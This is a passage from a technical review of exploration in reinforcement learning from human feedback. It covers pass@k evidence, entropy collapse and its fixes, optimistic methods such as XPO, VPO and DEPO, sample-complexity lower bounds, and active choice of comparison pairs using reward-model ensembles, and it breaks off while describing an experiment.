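Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can find solutions that the starting model could not, or only makes the model's existing solutions more frequent. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose the starting model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in 0.01%, so average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 1,000 attempts, the starting model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model has a 10% chance of solving B. Average pass@1,000 therefore falls from nearly 100% to 55%.

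*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern across several families of models and training algorithms, on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when the number of attempts, $k$, was large. The starting models could also already generate the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. The paper concludes that the starting model limits what this kind of training can achieve, whereas learning from a stronger model's answers can add new lines of reasoning.

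A high pass@k can reflect lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 63% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts. This objection applies less to the finding about lines of reasoning, which was not based only on final answers.

The length of training also matters. *ProRL* (2025) reported that much longer training on varied tasks, with a KL penalty and occasional resets of the reference model, raised pass@k above the starting model's, including on some tasks where the starting model failed every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can also take a model beyond its starting abilities. A curriculum could help because a model that has learned to solve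 moderately hard problems will sometimes solve harder ones, and training can then reinforce those successes.

Cui and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that there is a ceiling when entropy runs out, but attribute it to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself. Results from 2026 show that the choice of training method affects pass@k and single-attempt accuracy differently. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7-billion-parameter model with the best single-attempt accuracy on the mathematics test (77.2%) had a pass@64 of 92.6%, while models trained with two other methods reached 94.8% and 94.0%.

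These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so whether it can produce a solution depends on how many attempts we allow. Training can reinforce a rare solution only if the model samples it before its range of responses narrows too far. Short training on a fixed set of problems may therefore mostly make familiar solutions more likely, while longer training on well-chosen problems may find and reinforce rarer ones.

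### What carries over to learned rewards

Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a program checks the answer. The formula for the best policy and the covariance argument apply to any reward, so we should expect similar narrowing when a reward model supplies the score. The fitted curve may not apply to preference training, because Cui and colleagues chose checkable tasks to avoid reward model errors and left out the KL penalty that preference training normally uses.

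Pass@k has no direct equivalent for preferences because there is no correct answer to find. The closest comparison is between one response from the trained policy and the best of several from the starting model. In experiments by Kirk and colleagues, best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model beat PPO on summaries, so the supervised model could already produce responses at least as good as PPO's within 16 draws. PPO won on every instruction-following test set, but that doesn't prove it found anything new, since the supervised model might have matched it with more draws.

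A model's discoveries are also harder to trust when the reward is learned. A program can confirm that the answer is right when a mathematics model finds a solution that its starting model almost never produced. But when a chat model finds an unusual response with a high score, the reward model may have overrated it, and only new labels can show whether it did.

### Bonuses for entropy

The traditional remedy in reinforcement learning is to add the policy's entropy, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the objective. Cui and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the coefficient. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy grow out of control. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than the others. A KL penalty toward the reference model also kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

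*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an adaptive entropy bonus, which adjusts its coefficient during training to keep entropy above a chosen level. Researchers don't have to guess a fixed coefficient, but they still have to choose the level. Entropy bonuses also reward every kind of randomness equally, so a policy can increase its bonus by choosing odd words without producing new ideas.

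### Limits on a few influential tokens

A more targeted approach is to limit the updates that reduce entropy the most. Cui and colleagues subtract the average from each token's log-probability and from its advantage, then multiply the two differences to get the token's contribution to the covariance. The average contribution in one model was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Their Clip-Cov method picks a few high-covariance tokens at random and leaves them out of the update. Their KL-Cov method includes the highest-covariance tokens but penalises changes to their distributions.

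The researchers compared both methods with plain GRPO and with clip-higher, which raises PPO's limit on increases from 20% to 28%. The scores are percentages on mathematics tests:

| Method | 7B model, average of seven tests | 32B model, average of seven tests | 32B model, AIME 2024 | 32B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 69.7 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 69.5 |
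| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 67.2 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 74.5 |

At both model sizes, KL-Cov beat GRPO on all seven tests, while Clip-Cov was slightly worse than GRPO on AMC, another set of competition problems. Both methods intervene on at most 0.2% of tokens and need no extra responses. But the models' responses grew longer during training than with plain GRPO, so each one takes more compute to generate.

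In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, KL-Cov also had the highest average accuracy among 7-billion-parameter models, at 35.7%. Clip-Cov did best among 3-billion-parameter models, but the run that collapsed to 0.2% used Clip-Cov on the larger model. By then, most updates contained no high-covariance tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. No method consistently ranked first across model sizes and measures, and models with higher entropy were not consistently more accurate.

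Changing PPO's limits is the simplest option because it needs no new calculation. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports that well-chosen limits prevented entropy from collapsing and preserved the starting model's ability to explore, without reducing performance. Cui and colleagues had less success with clip-higher, which helped early in training but later became unstable.

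### Rewards for different responses

Other methods reward variety in whole responses. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several, including DivPO, which builds its training pairs to preserve good but rare responses, and CRPO, which adds rewards for novelty and surprise to the reward for usefulness. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also trains models for both quality and variety.

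These methods give up some quality in each training example. Suppose a program generates eight responses and chooses the most unusual of the four with the highest scores. If scores follow a normal distribution and unusual responses are no better or worse than others, the chosen response will score 0.73 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 1.42 for the best of eight. The loss may be worth accepting if the scores are unreliable or if users want several different responses, but it is harder to justify for factual questions.

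Prompting can also increase variety without any training. Zhang and colleagues asked the model for several responses at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. In creative writing, the responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those requested one at a time, and the method recovered about two-thirds of the variety the model had before fine-tuning. Quality fell when they asked for too many responses at once.

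Asking for a list seems to provide most of the benefit, and the stated probabilities may not help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original prompt with a simpler request to list all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, the simpler request covered 92.4% of the possible answers for a small Llama model and 92.8% for GPT-4o, compared with 89.3% and 77.6% for the original prompt.

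Either prompt could elicit more varied pairs of responses for raters to label, with little extra computation for generation, as long as the policy can still produce them. But these responses would come from a different distribution than the policy's answers to the original prompt, so PPO could not use them as ordinary samples.

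## When does sampling from the current model fail to find better responses?

Passive exploration relies on the current policy to generate a better response by chance. Xie and colleagues prove that this can fail for a very long time, even with only two possible responses and a new label in every round. They study online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and refits the policy with the DPO loss after each label. Their Proposition 2.1 covers any β below about 0.087. For each such β there is a reference model with which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the best value of the KL-penalised objective for

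$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. This is about 6 rounds when β is 0.05, 260 when it is 0.02 and 134,000 when it is 0.01.

### The two-response problem

Of the two responses, A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0.5, so raters prefer A in 62% of comparisons. The reference model gives A a probability of $\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is 8% when β is 0.05 and about 1 in 268,000 when β is 0.01.

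Online DPO starts from the reference model, so it usually draws B twice. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses, which is zero when the responses are identical. Every policy then has the same loss on that pair, so training on it does not move the policy away from the reference model. The next round probably draws B twice again. The chance of never drawing A in $T$ rounds is roughly 37%.

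The best policy generates A almost every time. Moving A from a probability of ε to near certainty adds a KL penalty of $\beta \log(1/\varepsilon) = 1/8$ and raises the reward by almost 0.5. When β is 0.01, the gap between the reference model and the best policy in reward minus KL penalty is therefore about 0.37, well above the 1/8 that the proof guarantees.

The same calculation explains why the number of rounds grows exponentially. A response whose reward is higher by Δ is worth adopting if its probability under the reference model is above roughly $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$. A smaller β therefore makes rarer responses worth finding, and the proof uses a reference model in which A becomes rarer as β falls. With a fixed reference model, the first A takes about $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds to appear whatever β is, so lowering β in a real training run does not by itself make good responses harder to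 find.

The proposition describes a worst case. It shows that a bad reference model exists, not that typical ones are bad. The proof lets the algorithm choose between only two policies, the reference model and the best policy, and breaks ties in favour of the reference model. It also uses only one prompt, so the policy can't learn from other prompts to make A more probable, as a real language model might.

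The values of β in the proposition also depend on the scale of the rewards. Li and Yan (2025) note in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the best values of β for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02. But we can't use these values to calculate a number of rounds for InstructGPT, because the proposition assumes a reward difference of exactly 0.5.

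Here both responses come from the current policy, but training still fails because the policy never generates the better response. This problem differs from the weakness of offline training that Tang and colleagues measured.

### Coverage and coverability

Song and colleagues measured coverage by the largest ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the reference model's probability for the same response. In the two-response problem with β = 0.01, this ratio is about 268,000.

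Coverability asks how good the coverage could be if we chose the best possible sampling distribution. If Π is the set of policies that training could produce, its coverability is

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi) = \min_{\mu}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\; x,\, y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

where μ can be any distribution over responses. For a single prompt, the best μ makes each response's probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy in Π gives it. The coverability is then the sum of those highest probabilities.

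Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of friction, and the reference model almost always answers in bullet points. Training could produce three policies, each of which generates only one kind of answer:

| Kind of answer | Probability under the reference model | Largest ratio to the reference model | Probability under the best μ | Largest ratio to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 98.9% | 1.01 | 1/3 | 3 |
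| Analogy | 1% | 100 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Worked example | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1/3 | 3 |

The reference model has a coverage ratio of 1,000, but the coverability is only 3. Adding a million ways to word each kind of answer would not change either number if all the policies divided their probability among the wordings in the same way. But if training could produce a separate policy for each of a thousand unrelated answers, the coverability would be 1,000.

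Low coverability means that a good sampling distribution exists, but the learner doesn't know which one it is. The learner has to move toward that distribution before labels show that the rare responses are good.

### Optimism

The standard way to explore in reinforcement learning theory is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner acts on the most favourable estimate of the rewards that is consistent with its data. It gets a high reward if the estimate is right, and otherwise collects new data that lower the estimate.

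Suppose one kind of answer has won 60 of 100 comparisons against a baseline and another has won 2 of 4. The second has the lower win rate, but four comparisons are too few to rule out that it is much better. Adding two standard errors to each win rate gives upper limits of about 70% and 100%, so an optimistic learner tries the second kind. If the second kind then wins half of 100 comparisons, its upper limit falls to 60%, and the learner returns to the first.

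With a language model, this approach requires estimating uncertainty for an enormous number of responses. Researchers can approximate that uncertainty with an ensemble of reward models, or use Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn plausible estimate instead of the most favourable one. Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, produces optimistic behaviour without estimating uncertainty.

### How XPO works

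XPO (exploratory preference optimisation) starts from the reference model and repeats four steps:

1. It draws a prompt $x$, one response $y$ from the current policy and one response $\tilde{y}$ from the reference model.
2. A rater marks the better of the two.
3. The labelled pair joins the dataset.
4. The training program computes the next policy from all the pairs so far by minimising

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{c,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{c,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{r,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{r,i} \mid x_i)}\right).$$

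The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first sum is new and favors policies that give low probability to the reference model's responses. The coefficient α sets the weight of the first sum. At the end, the method keeps the policy that scores best on validation data.

The link to optimism comes from the formula for the best policy. For any reward function, the highest achievable value of the KL-penalised objective is $\beta \log Z$. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

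$$\beta \log Z = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

for every response $y$. If we hold the reward of a typical reference response fixed, a policy that gives this response less probability is the best policy for a reward function with a higher achievable value. The new term therefore favours reward functions under which something much better than the usual response exists. The DPO loss rules out those that contradict the labels.

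In the two-response problem with β at 0.01, the first pair is again almost certainly B and B, so the DPO loss is the same for the reference model and the best policy. But the log probability of B is about 0 under the reference model and −37.5 under the best policy, so the new term makes XPO choose the best policy. In the second round, that policy generates A, the reference model generates B, and a rater compares them. XPO therefore starts generating A after one round, whereas online DPO may need more than 100,000 rounds.

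The optimistic guess is sometimes wrong. If raters had preferred B in 62% of comparisons, each label comparing A with B would have raised the A-generating policy's loss by about 0.09 on average, relative to the reference model's loss. This increase outweighs the new term if α is below roughly 0.0025. With a larger α, the policy would keep generating the worse response.

Drawing one response from the reference model also matters. Once the policy generates A almost every time, two draws from it would nearly always both be A, so annotators would rarely compare A with B. Xie and colleagues report that drawing both responses from the policy can prevent adequate exploration even when the reference model has good coverage. Their guarantee also holds if the second response comes from any other fixed distribution.

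Two other groups proposed similar methods at almost the same time. SELM (self-exploring language models) also adds an exploration bonus to DPO. VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation) applies optimism when it fits the reward model, looking for rewards that explain the labels well and allow a high achievable value. Since labels determine only differences in reward, VPO measures this value relative to a fixed "calibration" policy. VPO draws both responses from the current policy. According to Xie and colleagues, both methods did better than passive exploration in experiments. However, SELM had no bound on the number of labels needed, and VPO's bound covered only linear rewards and grew exponentially with the inverse of β.

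### What XPO guarantees

After $T$ rounds, with one label each, XPO's policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

$$(V + R)\, e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\, \log(|\Pi|\, T/\delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. $R$ is the largest possible reward, with rewards starting at zero. $V$ limits how large β times the log-ratio between a policy and the reference model can be, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce.

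Ignoring logarithmic factors, quadrupling the number of labels halves the shortfall. The number of labels needed for a given shortfall is proportional to the coverability and has no $e^{1/\beta}$ term. In the friction example, it therefore depends on 3 rather than 1,000.

The guarantee assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, that Π contains the best policy, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round. The last assumption is doubtful because the new term makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent can stop at a poor solution. The bound is also far too loose to be useful at any realistic number of labels, since $\log|\Pi|$ is about 89 billion for a network with 8 billion 16-bit parameters. It is still useful for identifying which properties of the problem increase the number of labels that exploration needs.

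### XPO's experiment

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta, over three training iterations. In each iteration, the current policy generated two responses to every prompt in a large batch, and a preference model served as the simulated rater. They compared XPO with the same procedure without the exploration term. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are automatic tests in which a strong language model compares the trained model's responses with a baseline's. The AlpacaEval scores here are corrected for length. GSM8K measures accuracy on school mathematics problems.

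| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| DPO, iteration 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| XPO, iteration 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| DPO, iteration 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| XPO, iteration 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| DPO, iteration 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, iteration 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |

XPO scored 2.0 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. The researchers warn that rerunning with a different random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

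They also compared XPO with a public model whose developers had generated eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and the worst. That model scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7) and GSM8K (78.62) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1). XPO used a quarter as many sampled responses, which reduces generation and scoring by a model but doesn't show that XPO would need fewer human labels.

The experiment differs in important ways from the algorithm that has the guarantee. It sampled both responses from the current policy, contrary to the theory's recommendation, and set α to 0.00001 in the first iteration, 0.000005 in the second and zero in the third. It therefore tests a small exploration bonus in ordinary iterative DPO.

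### When one response nearly always wins

Later work tried to remove the factor $e^{2R}$ from XPO's bound. The number of labels in the guarantee grows with the square of this factor, so raising $R$ from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by $e^{16}$, or almost 9 million. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that all earlier online RLHF algorithms, with or without active exploration, had a similar exponential dependence on $R$. According to the paper, this is likely to cause the most trouble where preferences are very lopsided, such as on questions with an objectively correct answer.

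The cause is that the logistic function flattens at large reward differences. The worse response wins only about once in 150 labels at a difference of 5 and about once in 400 at a difference of 6, so a learner that has seen the better response win 100 times in a row can't tell which difference is right.

Suppose two good responses have rewards 5 and 6 above a weak baseline's, and we want to know which is better. If we compare each with the baseline, we need about 2,000 labels per response before the difference in win rates is twice its standard error. If we compare the two responses with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 labels are enough.

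SE-POPO, the algorithm in that paper, bases its exploration on preferences rather than rewards. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe its bonus as the probability, according to the policy's implied rewards, that a new response would beat one from a separate sampling policy. They also explain that SE-POPO's theory measures success in win probability. On this scale, the two good responses above are almost equal against the weak baseline (99.3% and 99.8%), so the learner loses little by confusing them. The SE-POPO paper claims to give the first label requirement that grows only polynomially with the range of rewards, and reports that SE-POPO beat both exploratory and passive methods in experiments.

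### Optimism about the wrong comparisons

Li and Yan found a different fault in the optimistic methods. A label reduces uncertainty only about the two responses in the pair, and these may not be the responses the learner needs to compare.

The example for VPO has three responses. $a_0$ has a reward of 1, $a_1$ and $a_2$ have a reward of 0, and the reference model generates each a third of the time. The calibration policy mostly generates $a_0$. The first pair excludes $a_0$ with probability 4/9. The labels then don't rule out that $a_1$ or $a_2$ is far better than $a_0$, and VPO assumes this is the case because that assumption gives the highest achievable value. The next policy almost never generates $a_0$. Since VPO draws both responses from that policy, raters keep comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$, and their labels don't correct the mistake.

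With probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least 1/2 below the best policy for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{R/\beta}$ rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds if $R$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The reference model has excellent coverage in this example, so the failure comes from VPO's optimism. Drawing pairs from the reference model would compare $a_0$ with another response in 4 of every 9 rounds on average.

Drawing one response from the reference model avoids this but can waste labels in another way. In the second example, $a_0$ has a reward of 0, $a_1$ has a reward of $R$ and $a_2$ has a reward of $R - 2$. The reference model almost always generates $a_0$, and generates each of the others with probability $1/\kappa$. Nearly every label therefore compares $a_0$ with a much better response, which wins. The learner estimates high rewards for both $a_1$ and $a_2$ and generates each half the time, although raters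 would prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$ in 88% of direct comparisons.

Li and Yan prove that this can last for up to the smaller of κ and $\tfrac{1}{2}e^R$ rounds, and they apply the result to XPO and SELM. If $R$ is 8 and κ is 1,000, it can last for 1,000 rounds. Their proof guarantees only a 1 in 64 chance of a shortfall of at least 0.01, but the loss can be much larger in practice. With β at 0.1, a policy that splits its probability equally between $a_1$ and $a_2$ is about 0.93 below the best one.

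They fix this by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and by measuring optimism relative to the current policy instead of a fixed one. As the current policy improves, so does the previous policy it is compared with, so lopsided comparisons become less common. The total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with only polynomial dependence on the other quantities. Halving the average shortfall takes about 4.3 times as many labels when β is 0.1, close to the factor of 4 in XPO's bound, and 8 times as many when β is 1.

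The analysis covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the bound grows at least quadratically with the number of responses. The analysis can therefore help in choosing which pairs to compare, but it is little help in estimating how many labels a language model would need.

### Bonuses based on past comparisons

DEPO (data-dependent exploration for preference optimisation), the method of Zhang and colleagues, goes back to measuring uncertainty directly. A frozen copy of the reference model turns each response into a list of 512 numbers by averaging its internal activations and compressing the result. Subtracting one response's list from the other's gives a vector ψ that describes how the two responses differ. The method then adds up what past comparisons have covered in a matrix,

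$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \psi_s \psi_s^{\top},$$

and uses $b = \gamma_t\sqrt{\psi^{\top} V_t^{-1} \psi}$ as the uncertainty about a pair. If λ and $\gamma_t$ are both 1 and ψ has length 1, the uncertainty is 1 before any comparisons. It falls to 0.30 after ten comparisons that differ in the same direction and to 0.10 after 99.

In theory, a policy earns a larger bonus for generating responses that differ from their opponents in unfamiliar ways. The practical version calculates the bonus only on pairs already in the dataset, to save computing. For a past response $\tilde{y}$, the bonus is

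$$\sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\tilde{y} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{y} \mid x)} + b\right).$$

The logistic function is steepest at zero, so a larger $b$ strengthens the push toward a response only if training has already made that response much less probable. It weakens the push toward other responses. The practical version may therefore help the policy recover responses that became improbable too early, but it can't direct the policy toward responses that no policy has generated.

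The theory is less convincing. The bound on DEPO's total shortfall again contains an exponential factor in the scale of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues also give a version of the bound for diverse comparisons, which replaces a term proportional to $d\sqrt{T}$ with one proportional to $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in ψ and γ measures diversity. But they assume that ψ has a Euclidean norm of at most 1, so γ can't exceed $1/d$ and the new term is never smaller than the old one.

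In the experiments, all methods started from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, used the same simulated rater and ran for three iterations. A separate test used a 7-billion-parameter coding model and labelled pairs of programs by how many test cases they passed. "POPO" is the name that Zhang and colleagues use for the preference-based method. The table gives percentages after the third iteration:

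| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Medium coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5 | 14.5 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9 | 15.2 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2 | 15.0 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1 | 18.8 |

XPO leads DPO by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval, where the scores have stated margins of 0.6 to 0.7 points. The lead is almost the same as in XPO's original experiment, which makes that small advantage more believable. The win rates on held-out prompts are much closer together, and the same preference model supplied the training labels and judged the results.

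Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of choosing response pairs. Drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5% on the AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 91.7% when one came from the previous policy and one from the reference model. The average reward differed more (0.21 and −2.63, respectively). This fits Li and Yan's warning that a weak opponent makes comparisons too easy, although the other response also came from a different policy in each setting (current or previous).

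### Few labels, many sampled responses

All these bounds count labels. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count labels and sampled responses separately and show that saving the first does not necessarily save the second. In their setting, each judgement gives a numerical reward, but the main algorithm also extends to comparisons. They study a simple kind of policy in which a function φ describes each response by $d$ features and training learns one weight for each feature:

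$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This resembles training only the last layer of a network.

The important quantity is the coverage coefficient $C$, the largest ratio between the best policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. It is roughly the number of responses we have to draw from the reference model before a good one appears, so it measures something close to what pass@k measures. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm has only two options in the worst case. It can get feedback on at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text, or it can draw a number of samples at least proportional to

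$$\min\{\,C,\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; e^{\beta^2 d/2}\,\}.$$

The proof uses a problem in which one good response is hidden among many others. The algorithm has no access to that response's features until it samples the response. It can keep drawing from the reference model until the response appears, which takes about $C$ draws. Otherwise it has to guess feature weights that make the response likely, and the number of guesses grows exponentially with $d$. Better use of labels doesn't help, because there is nothing useful to label until the response appears.

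Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few labels if we accept this amount of sampling. In its first phase, it draws many pairs from the reference model and collects feedback only when the two responses differ in a direction that earlier feedback has not covered, using the same kind of measure as DEPO. The limit on how many pairs need feedback depends on $d$ and β but not on how many pairs the algorithm draws. In the second phase, it repeatedly fits a reward model, draws responses from the reference model, and keeps each with a probability that increases exponentially with its estimated reward. It does not use the estimate where feedback is too sparse to support it. Each round adds feedback on one response that passed this filter and one unfiltered response.

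The number of judgements grows with $d^2$ and does not depend on $C$, while the number of sampled responses is proportional to $C$. If one in 10,000 responses to a prompt is better, the program still has to generate about 10,000 to find one, but people may have to read only the few that differ from those they have already judged.

The trained policy still takes a lot of compute to run, because it consists of the reference model and a filter, and answering a single prompt can take about $C$ draws. Engineers could train an ordinary model to imitate the filtered responses, but the theorem doesn't cover that step.

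Foster and colleagues also prove that methods such as online DPO and XPO, which draw every response they label from a policy of the form above, cannot guarantee both few labels and a reasonable running time, whatever loss they use. The proof assumes a randomised version of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used but unproven conjecture that certain logic problems have no fast solution. XPO's guarantee of few labels still holds, but computing the policy it requires can be infeasible in the worst case. SpannerSampling avoids this limit because its filter produces distributions that no single setting of the weights could represent.

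These are worst-case results for policies with fixed features. A deep network changes its features during training, and real prompts may be much easier than the constructed ones. The lower bound is still a reason to care about the starting model, because supervised training that makes good responses ten times as common could reduce the number of samples needed about tenfold.

Exploring token by token might reduce the number of samples needed much further. If the best policy doubles the probability of each token in a 20-token response, it makes the whole response $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely, but the per-token ratio is only 2. Foster and colleagues describe a second algorithm that works backward from the last token and collects informative partial responses at each position. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the per-token ratio and the length of the response.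 The algorithm requires that the same kind of feature weights can represent the best policy at every token, which a reward linear in the features doesn't guarantee. The other factors in its bound are also much worse than SpannerSampling's, and the researchers regard it as a proof of concept.

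## Which comparisons are most worth asking a person to make?

One hundred responses to a prompt form 4,950 pairs that a rater could compare. Most of the labels would change the policy very little, either because the result is predictable or because neither response is good enough to matter. Active selection is meant to find the pairs whose labels would help most. Some methods also select which prompts to ask about, and use a reward model to label the rest.

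### The contextual dueling bandit

In a dueling bandit, the learner has to choose which two responses to a prompt $x$ the rater sees. Call them $y$ and $y'$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, measure the cost of a round by its regret,

$$R = r(x, y^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x,y) + r(x,y')\big],$$

where $y^*$ is the best response. If the best response has a reward of 3 and the learner shows the rater two responses with rewards of 3 and −1, the regret is 2.

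Whether regret matters depends on who reads the responses. When a chat service asks its users to choose between two answers, both answers should be good, so the learner should keep total regret low. Paid raters can compare bad responses without harm, so the learner should aim only for the best policy it can reach with a given number of labels. Bandit theorists call this goal best-arm identification. A selection rule that suits one goal may do poorly on the other.

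### Estimating epistemic uncertainty

Suppose a reward model predicts that raters will prefer one response to another 50% of the time. Raters may be evenly split, in which case more labels won't change the prediction. Or 90% of raters may favour the same response, but the labels so far don't show which one. It is worth paying for more labels only in the second case, where the uncertainty is epistemic. The prediction for a single label is 50% in both cases, so telling them apart requires predicting whether two labels on the pair will agree. The probability of agreement is 50% if raters are evenly split and 82% if 90% of them favour the same response.

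The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same labels, starting each from different random weights. Together they form an ensemble. Where labels are plentiful, every member has to fit them, so the members' predictions agree. Elsewhere, the predictions still depend on the starting weights and tend to differ. Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[L(\phi_k) + \lambda\,\lVert\phi_k - \phi_k^0\rVert^2\Big],$$

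where $L$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, $\phi_k$ are the weights of member $k$ and $\phi_k^0$ are its starting weights. The second term pulls each member toward its own starting point, which stops the members from becoming too similar.

An epistemic neural network generalizes this idea by taking an additional random input, $z$. Each value of $z$ produces a different plausible reward for the same response. In an ensemble, $z$ is the member's index. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used an ensemble of ten small networks on top of one frozen language model. After 40,000 labels, the ensemble and a single reward model predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting two labels jointly. Joint prediction is the test that separates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among raters.

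### Four ways to choose a pair

Suppose a prompt asks why ice floats, and an ensemble of three reward models scores five responses:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a clear paragraph | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B: a wordier version of A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C: an experiment to try in the kitchen | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D: a one-word answer | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
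| E: a rambling answer | −3 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

Passive exploration ignores the scores and takes two responses at random. There are ten pairs, so each has a 10% chance.

Boltzmann exploration uses a single score $r$ for each response and draws responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. If we use the averages as scores and set $\tau$ to 0.2, it compares A with B 92% of the time. All three members already predict a 62% chance that A wins this comparison, so the label is unlikely to change their ranking.

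Infomax calculates each member's preference probability for every pair and picks the pair where these probabilities vary most. For D against E, the probabilities are 95%, 5% and 95%, with a variance of 0.27. The variance for A against C is only 0.12, so infomax picks D and E, the two worst responses, for the rater to compare.

Double Thompson sampling picks a member at random and takes the response it scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different response. Member 1 scores C highest and the other two score A highest, so the rule compares A with C. Each selected response is the best one under some plausible reward model, so the rule explores without the optimistic bonuses that methods such as XPO add to the training loss.

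If the three members are equally likely to be right, a label on D and E, the pair infomax picks, gives 0.66 bits of information about which member is right. A label on A and C, the pair double Thompson sampling picks, gives 0.28 bits. But only 0.17 of the 0.66 bits concern which response is best, whereas all 0.28 bits do for A and C, so the label on A and C is more useful for finding the best response.

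### A tenth of the labels with a fixed language model

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared the four rules using prompts from a public dataset of requests for help. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, generated 100 candidates, and the rule being tested picked two. A simulated rater built on the much larger Gemini Pro labelled 32 pairs per round, and the program then updated the reward model but not the language model. For each of 2,048 new prompts, the system generated 100 responses and returned the one the reward model scored highest. The win rate measured how often the simulated rater preferred that answer to a single ordinary response.

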